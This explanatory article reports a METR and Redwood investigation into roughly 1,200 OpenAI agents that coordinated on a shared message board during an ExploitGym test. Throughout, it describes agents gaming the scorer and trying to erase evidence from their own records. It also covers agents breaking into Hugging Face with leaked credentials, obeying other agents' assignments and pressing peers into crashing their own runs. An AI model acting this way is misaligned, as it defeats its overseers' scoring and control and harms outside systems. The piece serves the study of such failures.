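# AI agents that gave up their own tasks to help the group: the cases METR documented

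## What did METR report, and how did the agents come to meet?

An AI agent is a running copy of an AI model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, contacted one another during a cybersecurity test OpenAI meant each to take alone. Some then risked their chance of passing, and some ended their attempts outright, so that the rest would learn something. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates incidents involving them, documented these cases with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

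Early on 9 July, an agent told the group that its working environment had crashed and then restarted, and several others wanted to find out whether they could cause this on purpose. An agent called 62370 asked another, 53927, to volunteer, and made clear that 53927 would be risking what little remained of its attempt. 53927 agreed, announced the experiment and did not report back. The record of its work stops right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents first called the loss likely, then called it confirmed, and warned everyone against repeating the test.

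### Who published what, and when

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes this case and others like it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, working mainly from a copy of the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. When they write that an agent believed or decided something, they are usually going by its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

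METR and Redwood published the report on 26 August 2026, about events that took place between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own agents were responsible, and two of its staff gave more details at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. Press accounts from those weeks can be off by a day or two. For example, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (Forlini, 2026) dates the break-in to 9 July, but OpenAI's later technical report and the timeline reconstructed by Wijk and colleagues both place it between 11 and 13 July.

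The cases came back into the news in the autumn through i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), which appeared on 18 November. Its subject is an analysis by Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University, a sociologist whose field is how people cooperate and stand by one another. Rubin offers three hypotheses about why a system built to finish its own task would give that task up. A reader could easily take the article for news of a second incident. It contains none. The incident is the July one and the cases are METR's. The single example that i24NEWS tells at any length, of an agent that doubted whether to give up its remaining time until others talked it round, closely matches an agent in the August report called EARLY[big]. (The "[big]" in such names stands for a part that OpenAI redacted.)

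### The test

Each agent in the test had one task and one attempt at it, called a run, which lasted until the agent submitted its answer or something shut it down. Each agent also had a budget, the amount of work it could still do before its run ended. OpenAI gave out very different budgets. Some agents had enough for several days, while others had almost used theirs up by the morning of 9 July. At the end of a run, an automatic program called the scorer decided whether the agent had passed.

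The tasks came from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in real programs, including the Linux kernel and the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run code that it has no permission to run, on a copy of the program set aside for the test. The proof of success is the flag, a secret string that an agent should be able to reach only by carrying out such an attack.

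In the published version of the test, an agent passes only if it captures the flag by using the assigned flaw. A second AI agent reads the whole attempt to judge whether it did. Wang and colleagues had good reason to add this check, because agents often capture the flag some other way. In their trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted. OpenAI's instructions to its agents in July included the same rule.

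A bug can make a program crash or misbehave without giving an attacker any control over it, and an expert may need a long time to tell whether a bug can be exploited. Wang and colleagues do not have a known solution for every task, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. On the full set of 898, that would be roughly 270 to 360 unintentionally broken tasks.

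An agent with a broken task can work for as long as its budget lasts and never find an honest way to pass. It could stop and say so, as some models do. In Wang and colleagues' trials, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently finished early after judging that an attacker could not use the flaw. But Wang and colleagues also saw agents reach the same conclusion and then look for entirely different ways in. Most of the agents in the July incident were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, and these mostly kept looking. With the intended route closed, they could succeed only by finding another way to get the scorer to pass them.

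Wijk and colleagues point out that the kind of task mattered too. An agent working on a software flaw is likely to think of fetching another version of the software or looking for instructions online. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but had left them a single internal service for installing software packages, which all of them used.

### How the agents found one another

Agents had exchanged messages through the shared service before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note on the service asking for it. By the next day, other agents had started finding such notes and adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to a group of ExploitGym agents that were using the service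 to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the old messages, and tightened some controls. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response had not yet seen how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

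OpenAI also notes that the HPIM agents were trained during the weeks when the earlier message board was up. So the idea may not have been entirely new to the July agents, although the chains of thought that Wijk and colleagues quote read as if the agents were discovering it.

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, each in its own closed-off environment. One of them later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible because the program threw away whatever the agent's assigned flaw produced, and no other part of the program used it. It had also noticed traces of other agents on the shared service and reasoned that some of them might have the same task or a similar one. Late in the evening of 8 July, it left a short message where they might see it, asking for ideas.

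That request started the main message board. Other agents had opened another board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it, and it stayed smaller. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. One newcomer wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". More agents arrived as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had taken part. They had sent over 70,000 messages and files, including around 6,000 files.

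Twelve hundred is a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues selected transcripts for contact with the message board, so their findings cover the agents that met and are little evidence of how the others behaved.

Nearly all of the agents that met were copies of a single model, HPIM. It was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and OpenAI shut it down after the incident. About 95% of the agents involved in the later attack on Hugging Face were HPIM, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Among the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received from a search for agents in contact with the message board, Sol's share was nearer 10%, or 122 out of 1,196. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop Sol from doing dangerous cybersecurity work, because the test was meant to measure what the models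 could do without them.

At first the agents mostly asked each other questions. Within a day or so they were mainly sharing information and ideas, mostly about ways to cheat, though some agents with identical tasks also formed teams to look for a proper solution. They took names, gave each other assignments, and agreed on words such as HOLD and VETO to keep one agent from spoiling another's work. But one agent announced a risky step, gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

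### What "poisoned" meant

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the flags could be worked out from public information. Another agent later captured its own flag and confirmed that it matched the one worked out this way. From then on, the agents could produce the right answer to any of their tasks without solving it.

The agents held back from submitting their flags. They had read the ExploitGym paper, knew about the second check, and expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared in their transcripts and fail them if that came before any real attack. The agents called an agent that had already seen its flag this way "poisoned", because the earlier sighting would stay in its record even if it later captured the flag properly or made it look that way. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks.

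As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never built the second check into its version of the test, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Hundreds of agents, believing the check existed, spent the following days trying to get past it.

One agent, PHASEONE[big], coordinated much of that effort. It found the message board on the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the board started, and introduced itself as having the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. PHASEONE[big] was itself poisoned, so it wanted a way to make a flag look honestly won and a way to remove the evidence that an agent had seen the flag too early. It sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the message board during the periods when it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts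 of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

A lone agent could not have done some of this work, however large its budget. For example, an agent can't find out for itself what the scorer does after it submits its answer, because its run is over by then. With a message board, other agents can receive whatever it manages to send back. The result of an experiment that may crash the agent running it is also useless to a lone agent, but it may be valuable to a group. Wijk and colleagues call such trials self-risking experiments, meaning that an agent risks failing its own task to gain information for the others. Agent 53927 ran one of them. Poisoned agents were obvious candidates to run them because they believed they had probably failed already.

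### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the same search for clues about the scorer. Some agents thought that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at the test, which would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and shared them with the group. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release private data. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the message board at the time took part, and the total reached about 700. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files were about the attack.

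Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It marked 97 as wanting the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The researchers did not have time to check the sorting closely, so these figures are rough, especially the 21. The transcripts show more clearly that the agents knew they had gone beyond their task. One noted that breaking into outside systems was not part of the assignment, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

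At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Most of the agents that stopped probably never submitted an answer, and it is unknown whether their efforts would have earned a pass. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

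## What did the agents risk, and how were they persuaded?

The agents began taking risks for one another two days before they attacked Hugging Face. An agent could lose its chance of passing if an experiment damaged its task or disrupted the scorer, and it could lose the rest of its budget if an experiment ended its run early. An agent with a broken task may not have had much to lose, but the agents described both as losses, and a few hesitated over them.

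Much of the help agents gave each other involved far less sacrifice than that. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared what they discovered even when sharing did nothing for their own tasks. In their paraphrase, one agent wondered whether a peer's success would somehow improve its own score, left the question open, and decided to help anyway because that would be altruistic and it had a large budget. Another agent thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery from others who had their own deadlines, although it also noted that nobody had instructed the agents to help each other. The investigators did not notice any free-riding, such as agents trying to steer the group's work towards their own tasks.

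Self-risking experiments could cost an agent much more. Wijk and colleagues do not say how many agents ran one. These are the cases they describe in most detail:

| Agent | Who asked | What it could lose | What the group hoped to learn | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early volunteers, 9 July | Nobody in particular; 49903 had suggested the idea | A pass, if the experiment disturbed the scorer | What happens during scoring | A few got a signal back to the group |
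| 53927 | 62370 | The small budget it had left | Whether agents could cause a restart | Its transcript stops right after the experiment |
| TGA14565NEW | Apparently nobody | Its run | Whether agents could interfere with their own records | The test worked, and the transcript ends about 22 seconds later |
| Seven agents, evening of 9 July | Unclear | Their runs | Probably the same | All stopped within five minutes |
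| An unnamed agent | An agent that authorised the test | Almost certainly its pass | Whether agents could change how a task was set up | It decided to go ahead; result unknown |
| KAM1196A | A coordinator, then ARVO36861B | Almost certainly its pass, and its remaining budget | The same | It seems to have agreed; result unknown |
| URI23816B | A recruiter | A pass, if the experiment disturbed the scorer | How scoring starts | It sent back useful information |
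| EARLY[big] | Several agents | A very large budget | More about scoring | It agreed; result unknown |
| 49903 | Nobody | A pass | Whether agents could influence the scoring | It withdrew minutes before submitting |

### The first volunteers

By the morning of 9 July, 49903 had suggested using the message board to learn about the scorer. An agent about to submit could arrange for the group to receive a message when scoring began, and the others would know a little more about how OpenAI graded the tasks.

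The agent that tried this would get nothing for it. A mistake could interrupt the scorer and fail the task, and by the time any message arrived, the agent would have stopped. At least some of the agents understood this. One considered whether it might get some working time after submitting, in which case it could use the result, and concluded that it probably wouldn't. It went on, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." Another reasoned that it would not see the evidence after it exited and that going ahead would be altruistic. (That is the investigators' paraphrase, since OpenAI let them quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word.)

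These two agents probably did not hope to use the result themselves, because in their written reasoning both considered whether they would benefit and found that they would not. Their behavior alone could not show this, since an agent that did hope to use the result would have behaved the same way.

Some agents near the end of their budgets took up the idea within hours. Several set off false alarms while testing their arrangements and apologised to the group. A few got a message back that the real scorer had clearly triggered. These first messages usually showed only that scoring had started, but they proved that information could reach the group after an agent had stopped. The number of attempts is hard to determine, since Wijk and colleagues found 351 messages that looked like such signals but expect that most were false alarms or something else.

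After that morning, interest in the idea faded for a while.

### Restarts and crashes

The experiment that ended 53927's run began after another agent's working environment happened to crash and restart. Early on 9 July, that agent, 10147, asked the whole group whether anyone else had seen this happen. It wanted to know what had triggered the restart and whether agents could cause one. Others asked questions, and 10147 described the incident in a series of messages. It thought that the program it had to attack had restarted too. This interested the others a great deal, because they were looking for ways to change how their tasks were set up, and a restart might let them do that.

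Agent 62370 asked agent 53927 to deliberately crash its environment, though nobody knew whether an environment crashed this way would come back. 62370 told 53927 to save its work first, announce exactly what it was going to do, and try one method and then another. It added that the others would be watching the board.

When agent 53927 did not report back, the other agents first judged the damage "LIKELY_PERMANENT" and then wrote, "CONFIRMED_PERMANENT_DO_NOT_DUPLICATE_ANYONE_TEST." They had little evidence besides its silence, but the transcript suggests they were right.

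The group learned from the loss that one way of forcing a restart was too dangerous to repeat. Agents became much more careful about trying to cause restarts and paid more attention to the ones that happened anyway. These came in waves, and the agents blamed a shortage of memory until enough of them reported restarts without one. The coordinating agent PHASEONE[big] later put an agent called US58 in charge of the problem and asked for a "NONDESTRUCTIVE" method or evidence that the restarts followed a schedule. US58 made little progress. Another agent, NEWSIG, then built a system that sent automatic reports for as long as its environment kept running, so the group would know when a restart had interrupted it. This required far less sacrifice than asking another agent to crash itself. Wijk and colleagues believe the system revealed a minor detail about how restarts worked, though they did not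 have time to confirm this. They found no evidence that any agent had deliberately caused a restart by 13 July.

Even an agent that survived a restart lost recent memories, because the restart returned its memory to an earlier state. One agent found messages on the board that it had clearly written but could not remember sending. Some agents began leaving copies of their notes on the board so that they could resume their work after a restart.

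Other agents seem to have ended their own runs by accident while testing ways to interfere with the records of their own work. A test that went wrong could cut the agent off from its tools or bring down its whole environment. TGA14565NEW got such a test to work, apparently before the group had a widely shared method, and its transcript ends about 22 seconds later.

On the evening of 9 July, ARVO66040 warned other agents to stop an experiment because the volunteers running it on themselves had all suddenly stopped posting. Wijk and colleagues checked how many runs had ended around then. Seven agents had stopped in the five minutes before the warning, and no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. This cluster fits ARVO66040's report, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that the agents had caused their own runs to end. One or more of the seven may have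 stopped for unrelated reasons, since up to four runs sometimes ended within five minutes anyway.

Another agent had told 53927 plainly that it might lose its remaining budget. The agents that crashed while testing may have known that their experiments were dangerous, but there is no record of them weighing the loss of their runs beforehand. TGA14565NEW in particular may simply have made a mistake. Such tests did not always end a run. PHASEONE10841, which had started the message board, tried one safely when its budget had almost run out, and Wijk and colleagues found successful tests in at least 96 transcripts. Agents also tried to make the tests safer for each other. The improved method that DAVJUL7 published on 11 July included notes on how an agent could avoid disabling its own run.

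Some agents had more to lose than others, and the group took this into account. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent called GSTX[big] announced a method it had tested successfully, and DUPB immediately asked whether the method could help it pass. GSTX[big] told DUPB to hold off because DUPB was not poisoned, and a failed attempt might poison it by revealing its flag. GSTX[big] described an unpoisoned agent's score as "MORE_VALUABLE" and suggested a safer test that did not involve the flag.

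By the same reasoning, a poisoned agent was one the group could spare.

### PHASEONE[big] and the recruiters

PHASEONE[big] made the experiments more organised. When it joined, many agents were already working on ways to get past the scorer, but it saw "too many duplicate efforts". It decided it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything", and began handing out work.

PHASEONE[big] was most influential at the start. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when its own activity had fallen and other coordinators had become busier. These figures, like the overall average of about a tenth, are approximate because they come from comparing two different ways of counting assignments. The 9 sampled agents whose work traced back to PHASEONE[big] were not necessarily asked to risk their runs. Many of its assignments were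 ordinary research, such as checking another agent's results, and a few early ones were to find an honest way to solve PHASEONE[big]'s own task.

It also did some of the dangerous work itself. When it started a project on interfering with agents' own records, it split the early research with two others. Several agents later lost their runs because of that project.

For the scoring experiments, though, it worked through recruiters. It had read the first volunteers' reports and wanted to know exactly how scoring started and, if possible, whether the agent running the experiment had passed or failed. It put 33340B in charge, then OUR50414, and later 36861, and told them to find agents near the end of their budgets. The recruiter was often an agent that could keep running for a long time.

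Dividing the work this way makes sense for a coordinator, because an agent with little budget left can't do much with a new discovery, while an agent with days left can build on it, and so can all the others. But it also put most of the risk on agents with small budgets and gave most of the benefit to agents with large ones, including the recruiters.

The result PHASEONE[big] hoped for would have been more useful than the agent realized, because if one agent had submitted its worked-out flag and managed to tell the others that it had passed, they would have had good reason to doubt that the second check existed. No agent seems to have got such a message through by 13 July.

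Recruiters had little to offer in return. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades on the message board, including one in which two agents agreed to watch over each other's work in case either crashed. But recruiters could not repay an agent whose run had ended, so they had to persuade agents with reasons or rely on the agents' willingness to go along with the group.

Many agents were very willing to join group projects. One that had just found the board wrote, "Wow huge distributed agent swarm", and immediately considered joining the team that was studying restarts. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often joined existing projects without much thought about whether this would help with their own tasks. They also suggest that agents may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions. A researcher they spoke to pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate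 with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but the investigators did not look into it. OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of messages between agents, the impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

Recruiters could also argue to poisoned agents that they had already failed. Most of the agents on the board had little hope of passing honestly anyway. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved correctly by any model, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

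### The agents that agreed

In some experiments, an agent had to disable part of its own task to test whether the group could change how tasks were set up. If the experiment failed, the agent could not undo the damage and would almost certainly fail its task.

In one case, the agent authorising an experiment of this kind told the agent that would run it to go ahead "if you accept permadeath", a video game term meaning that a character who dies can't come back. Like 62370, the authorising agent stated the consequence before the experiment and left the decision to the agent that would face it.

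The other agent believed it was poisoned and that the scorer might reject its answer even if it later captured the flag properly. It wrote, "For our own, no way fix." It noted that it had permission if it accepted the condition, and that it had to decide. Its last reason was "Team asks test," and it decided to run the experiment.

Wijk and colleagues do not report what happened to the agent. They never saw the wider project succeed, and they think it plausible that the plan had no basis. If so, the agent gave up its task to test a wrong idea, and no number of volunteers could have made the plan work.

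KAM1196A was harder to persuade. It had promised to run the same kind of experiment, and its first reason was obedience: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours.

ARVO36861B wrote to hold KAM1196A to its promise. (ARVO36861B may be 36861, one of the recruiters PHASEONE[big] had appointed, but agents with the same task could share a number.) The message told KAM1196A that it was already poisoned, so there would be "NO scoring value loss", while the "oracle" would save hundreds of others, and it ended "please honor commit". In computing, an oracle is a source of answers that its users can't work out themselves, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents used the word for the information an experiment would produce.

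KAM1196A then did what it called an "emotional check". It noted that the step was irreversible and that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", and then wrote, "We'll honor."

The message from ARVO36861B seems to have had a strong effect on KAM1196A, whose reasoning included all three of the message's points. KAM1196A wrote that the information had high value to many agents, that having seen its flag early lowered its own value, and that it would keep its word, using the same verb as the message. It also cited fairness, which was not in the message. KAM1196A had already agreed once before it received the message, so it may have agreed in the end without it. But its reasoning shows that it was reluctant to lose its budget and then adopted ARVO36861B's argument for losing it.

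It is less clear what KAM1196A did next. Wijk and colleagues do not know whether it went through with the experiment, and they are not certain of the wording of its message, which they put together from two fragments. On the morning of 11 July, an agent of the same name was excited about a technique that, on their tentative reading of its reasoning, it thought might help it pass. They do not date the argument with ARVO36861B, but if it came later that morning, KAM1196A may have had more hope of passing than ARVO36861B allowed.

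The recruiters' clearest success was URI23816B. The agents they had found for the scoring experiments on 10 July don't seem to have got any information back to the group. Early on 11 July they recruited URI23816B, which the others considered especially promising. The group put far more work into this attempt. A dozen or more agents seem to have offered suggestions, files or corrections, although Wijk and colleagues say half a dozen elsewhere in their report.

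Some of the advice was wrong. An agent called ARC23991NEW had noticed the interval between two large waves of restarts and believed that another was coming. It warned URI23816B and persuaded agents to speed up their plans. The next wave came much later than ARC23991NEW had predicted.

Even so, after URI23816B submitted its answer, the group received a message showing the beginning of the exact command that started the scorer. Most of the helpers' more ambitious hopes for the experiment seem to have failed, but later agents could use this fragment to target their own experiments more precisely.

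An agent working alone could hardly have got this result, but it was small for the effort involved. By 13 July the agents had still not found what they wanted, a general way to get past the scorer. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents towards their goals and how much distracted them.

EARLY[big] agreed to one of the later experiments, a case that i24NEWS appears to have retold in November. It was not the sort of agent that recruiters usually looked for. It was poisoned, but it had a very large budget left, and the others wanted it to end its run early for an ambitious experiment on the scorer. EARLY[big] doubted that this was a good trade, writing, "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?"

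The other agents told EARLY[big], "GO ... SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". The words that Wijk and colleagues quote are an order with no argument. EARLY[big] justified the sacrifice in its own reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

EARLY[big] already knew it was poisoned when it objected, and the quoted exchange gave it no new information about its chances. The difference was that other agents had pressed it to go ahead. That makes it a better example of persuasion than the agents with almost no budget left, which may not have needed much persuading. It is a weaker example of a completed sacrifice, because Wijk and colleagues found the attempt late in their investigation and could not determine how it went.

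### The agent that withdrew

Agent 49903 had originally suggested the scoring experiments. As its run neared its end, it had a more ambitious version ready, and it seems to have wanted to learn whether agents could influence the scoring. If they could, they might be able to pass without the flags they had worked out.

Then it began to doubt that the experiment was worth the risk. It was already more than 90% confident in the evidence behind the worked-out flags. The experiment would help only if those flags were wrong, and the agent estimated that this would matter in under 5% of cases. It first put the risk of sabotaging its own task at over 10%, then raised that to "maybe >20%" and concluded, "Don't."

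There is no record of anyone asking agent 49903 to run the experiment or pressing it to continue. It removed what it had set up minutes before it submitted its answer. By then, several other agents had used their last minutes to try the idea it had given them.

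## Did the agents really have anything to lose?

Agent 49903 withdrew because it thought it had a pass to protect. Several of the agents that went ahead thought they had no pass to lose. People who read the August report soon disagreed about whether these agents had sacrificed anything. In *Import AI 471*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark credits the agents with "a kind of selflessness" and "enlightened self-sacrifice", and says the incident made him more worried that humans could lose a conflict with machines. Others have replied that the agents gave up nothing because they believed they were doomed anyway. Dwarkesh Patel put this objection to Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*.

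### Behavior and motive

Part of the disagreement is about the word "altruism", which has two meanings. It can describe behavior that benefits others and leaves the agent worse off. Biologists use the word this way about honeybees, which can die after stinging an intruder, and they don't need to know what the bee wants. It can also describe a motive, when an agent acts because it wants others to benefit.

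Altruistic behavior and altruistic motives can occur separately. If an agent crashes itself because another agent told it to, and the group learns something, its behavior is altruistic even if it cares about nobody. If it gives up its task for an experiment that could never have worked, its motive may be altruistic even though nobody gains. We need to know what the agent actually lost and what the others gained to judge its behavior, and what it believed about both to judge its motive.

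A little arithmetic helps with this. Let p be the agent's chance of passing if it carries on with its own task, and suppose that volunteering for an experiment would cost it that whole chance. Let q be the chance that the experiment works, N the number of other agents it would help, and d the amount by which it would raise each one's chance of passing. On average, the group then loses p passes and gains q × N × d, so it comes out ahead when

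q × N × d > p.

An agent that cares only about its own score ignores everything on the left, because all of that goes to others. It would lose p by volunteering and gain nothing, so it never volunteers unless p is negligible.

The published results of Wang and colleagues are a rough guide to a realistic value of p. The best model in their trials, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours, or about 17%. Suppose an unpoisoned agent with an average task has a 17% chance of passing, and a poisoned agent estimates its own chance at 1%. The other figures are invented: the experiment has a 10% chance of working, and if it works, each agent it helps becomes one percentage point more likely to pass.

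| Volunteer | Agents helped (N) | Chance it gives up (p) | Passes the others gain, on average | Net result for the group | An agent that cares only about its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | +0.09 | Hardly minds either way |
| Unpoisoned | 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 | Refuses |
| Unpoisoned | 300 | 0.17 | 0.30 | +0.13 | Refuses |

The poisoned agent loses so little by volunteering that its decision is very weak evidence of its motive. It might care about the group, or it might volunteer for some trivial reason, such as another agent asking it to. Self-interest is a much less plausible explanation when an unpoisoned agent volunteers to help 300 others.

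The size of the group makes a big difference. If an experiment had the same 10% chance of helping all 1,200 agents on the message board, it would need to raise each one's chance by only about 0.14 percentage points to offset an unpoisoned volunteer's loss. So an agent that cared equally about every agent's score could easily persuade itself to give up its own, especially if it overestimated the experiment's chance of working.

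Many of the real experiments also sacrificed less than this, because they only put the agent's chance of passing at risk. An agent that tried to send a signal during scoring would lose its pass only if its arrangement disrupted the scorer. If the probability of disruption is r, the agent's chance of passing, p, falls by r × p. For an unpoisoned agent with r at 10%, that is less than two percentage points.

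### What the agents thought they were giving up

The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and appealed to poisoned ones. A selfless choice by such an agent looks the same as an indifferent one, so the recruits' choices are poor evidence of altruism.

However, if the group had found a way to remove the evidence against poisoned agents, one with enough budget left could still have passed. A large budget could therefore help even a poisoned agent, which may be why EARLY[big] worried that it would forfeit "our chance" by ending its run early. When it later called its own prospects "maybe already near zero", it may have lowered its estimate to fit a decision the others had pressed it to make.

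An unpoisoned agent with an impossible task might reasonably have volunteered for the "permadeath" experiments out of self-interest. If an easier version prepared by the group had replaced the disabled task, the volunteer could have gained a task it was able to solve. Wijk and colleagues are not sure whether the replacement was an easier task or only a dummy for testing the method. The agent whose reasoning they quote seems to have believed that only the others could gain, though by its own account it was giving up very little.

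The best evidence of an altruistic motive comes from an agent in the first wave of scoring experiments, before PHASEONE[big] had appointed any recruiters for them. This is the agent that called its diagnostics "not useful to us" and decided to add them anyway. Earlier in the same passage it wrote, "if exploit succeeds, task ends". It seems to have thought its attempt might pass, so its p was probably not zero. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether the agent was poisoned. If it wasn't, it put a real chance of passing at slight risk to get information it knew it could not use. An agent that cared only about its own score would have left the diagnostics out.

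### The check that did not exist

The agents were wrong about what they stood to lose, because they were wrong about the scorer.

The agents' mistake was reasonable, because the ExploitGym paper and OpenAI's instructions both said that only the assigned flaw counted. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents also read several versions of the scorer on GitHub, which seemed to confirm their fear.

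But OpenAI had apparently left the second check out of its version of the test, so the agents had p backwards. An agent that had seen its worked-out flag thought it had almost no chance of passing, when its answer would almost certainly pass. The group therefore treated poisoned agents as the ones it could spare, although they were ready to pass at once. To protect unpoisoned agents, it warned them not to look at their flags, which kept them from the easiest way to pass.

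The benefits to the group shrink too. The other agents could also have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out themselves, so most of what they might learn from an experiment could not have raised their chances much. The main exception was learning that there was no second check, which would have been very useful. With p close to 1 and d close to zero, nearly all of these experiments were not worthwhile for either the group or the volunteer.

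So some of the agents probably gave up a pass. This is an inference, since Wijk and colleagues do not report the volunteers' scores and did not look carefully at what agents submitted when their budgets ran out. But an agent that has run out of ideas has little reason not to submit the one answer it has, even if it expects to fail, and it can't do that once its run has crashed. Agents such as 53927 and TGA14565NEW may have lost a pass this way, if they would otherwise have submitted the worked-out flag.

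KAM1196A may have given up a passing answer more directly. ARVO36861B told it to finish "WITH_DUMMY_WRONG_NOT_HMAC". HMAC is the name of the method behind the worked-out flags, and the agents also used it for the flags themselves. So ARVO36861B was apparently asking KAM1196A to submit a deliberately wrong answer and hold back the flag. The investigators reconstructed the message from two fragments, and both contain this instruction. If KAM1196A did as it had promised, it submitted an answer that could not pass instead of one that would have, after another agent had assured it that it had nothing to lose.

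This would have been a pass only because the scorer recorded it as one. OpenAI had asked each agent to exploit a particular flaw, and an agent whose flaw could not be exploited had no honest pass to give up. Whether the agents lost anything therefore depends on whether one counts honest solutions or recorded scores, and the agents were clearly trying to get the score.

It is also unclear whether the volunteers' losses benefited anyone. By 13 July, the experiments had not produced a general way to get past the scorer. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model later found the old messages and built on them. By 19 July, these agents had replaced their tasks with versions the group had modified, which was the goal of the permadeath experiments. The earlier agents' work may have helped them, but agents had also gained administrator access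 to the shared service by then, and Wijk and colleagues believe that this alone would have made the replacement straightforward.

### Whose benefit was 49903 weighing?

Agent 49903 is unusual because it gave numerical estimates for its decision. It thought its experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. Its reasoning is unclear about whether the 5% referred to a benefit to itself or to the group.

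Wijk and colleagues think agent 49903 was weighing the value of a discovery against the risk to its own task. Cotra says that it "chickened out", and she sees the case as part of a wider pattern. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents' altruism "was not absolute" and that they would accept a loss if the benefit to the others was big, but not if it was small. She adds that a number of agents considered making a sacrifice and decided against it, although the report describes only 49903's refusal at any length.

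The same figures are also consistent with a more selfish motive. The experiment was meant to test a way of passing without the worked-out flag, which might have saved 49903's own score if the flag turned out to be wrong. On that reading, the agent was comparing a gain of at most five percentage points in its own chance of passing with a risk of twenty or more, and would have refused even if it had been alone.

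The same experiment could have been worth running for the group. The agents had worked out all their flags by the same method, so if 49903's was wrong, the others' were probably wrong too, and many of them would have needed an alternative. Suppose the discovery could have helped 76 agents, the number that had posted on the board after its first six hours, and would have raised each one's chance of passing by ten percentage points. That is 7.6 extra passes, and 5% of 7.6 is 0.38. The experiment also carried a 20% risk of losing one pass, an expected loss of at most 0.2. The group would have gained on average as long as the experiment had a slightly better than even chance of working.

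49903 did not do this calculation, at least in the words Wijk and colleagues quote. It compared the 5% directly with the 20%, without counting the agents it might help, which makes most sense if both figures concern only whether 49903 itself would pass. But it also noted that the new method would fail a strict check. If it believed such a check existed, it would have expected the discovery to help nobody very much, so even an agent that cared about the group would have refused. The selfish reading fits the figures somewhat better, but the passage is too short to settle the matter.

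### Motives for joining the attack

The only count of the agents' motives is the one that Wijk and colleagues had an AI model make for 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Besides the 97 that were interested in the scorer and the 21 that wanted to help their peers or the group, the model found that:

- 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts
- 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or login credentials more generally
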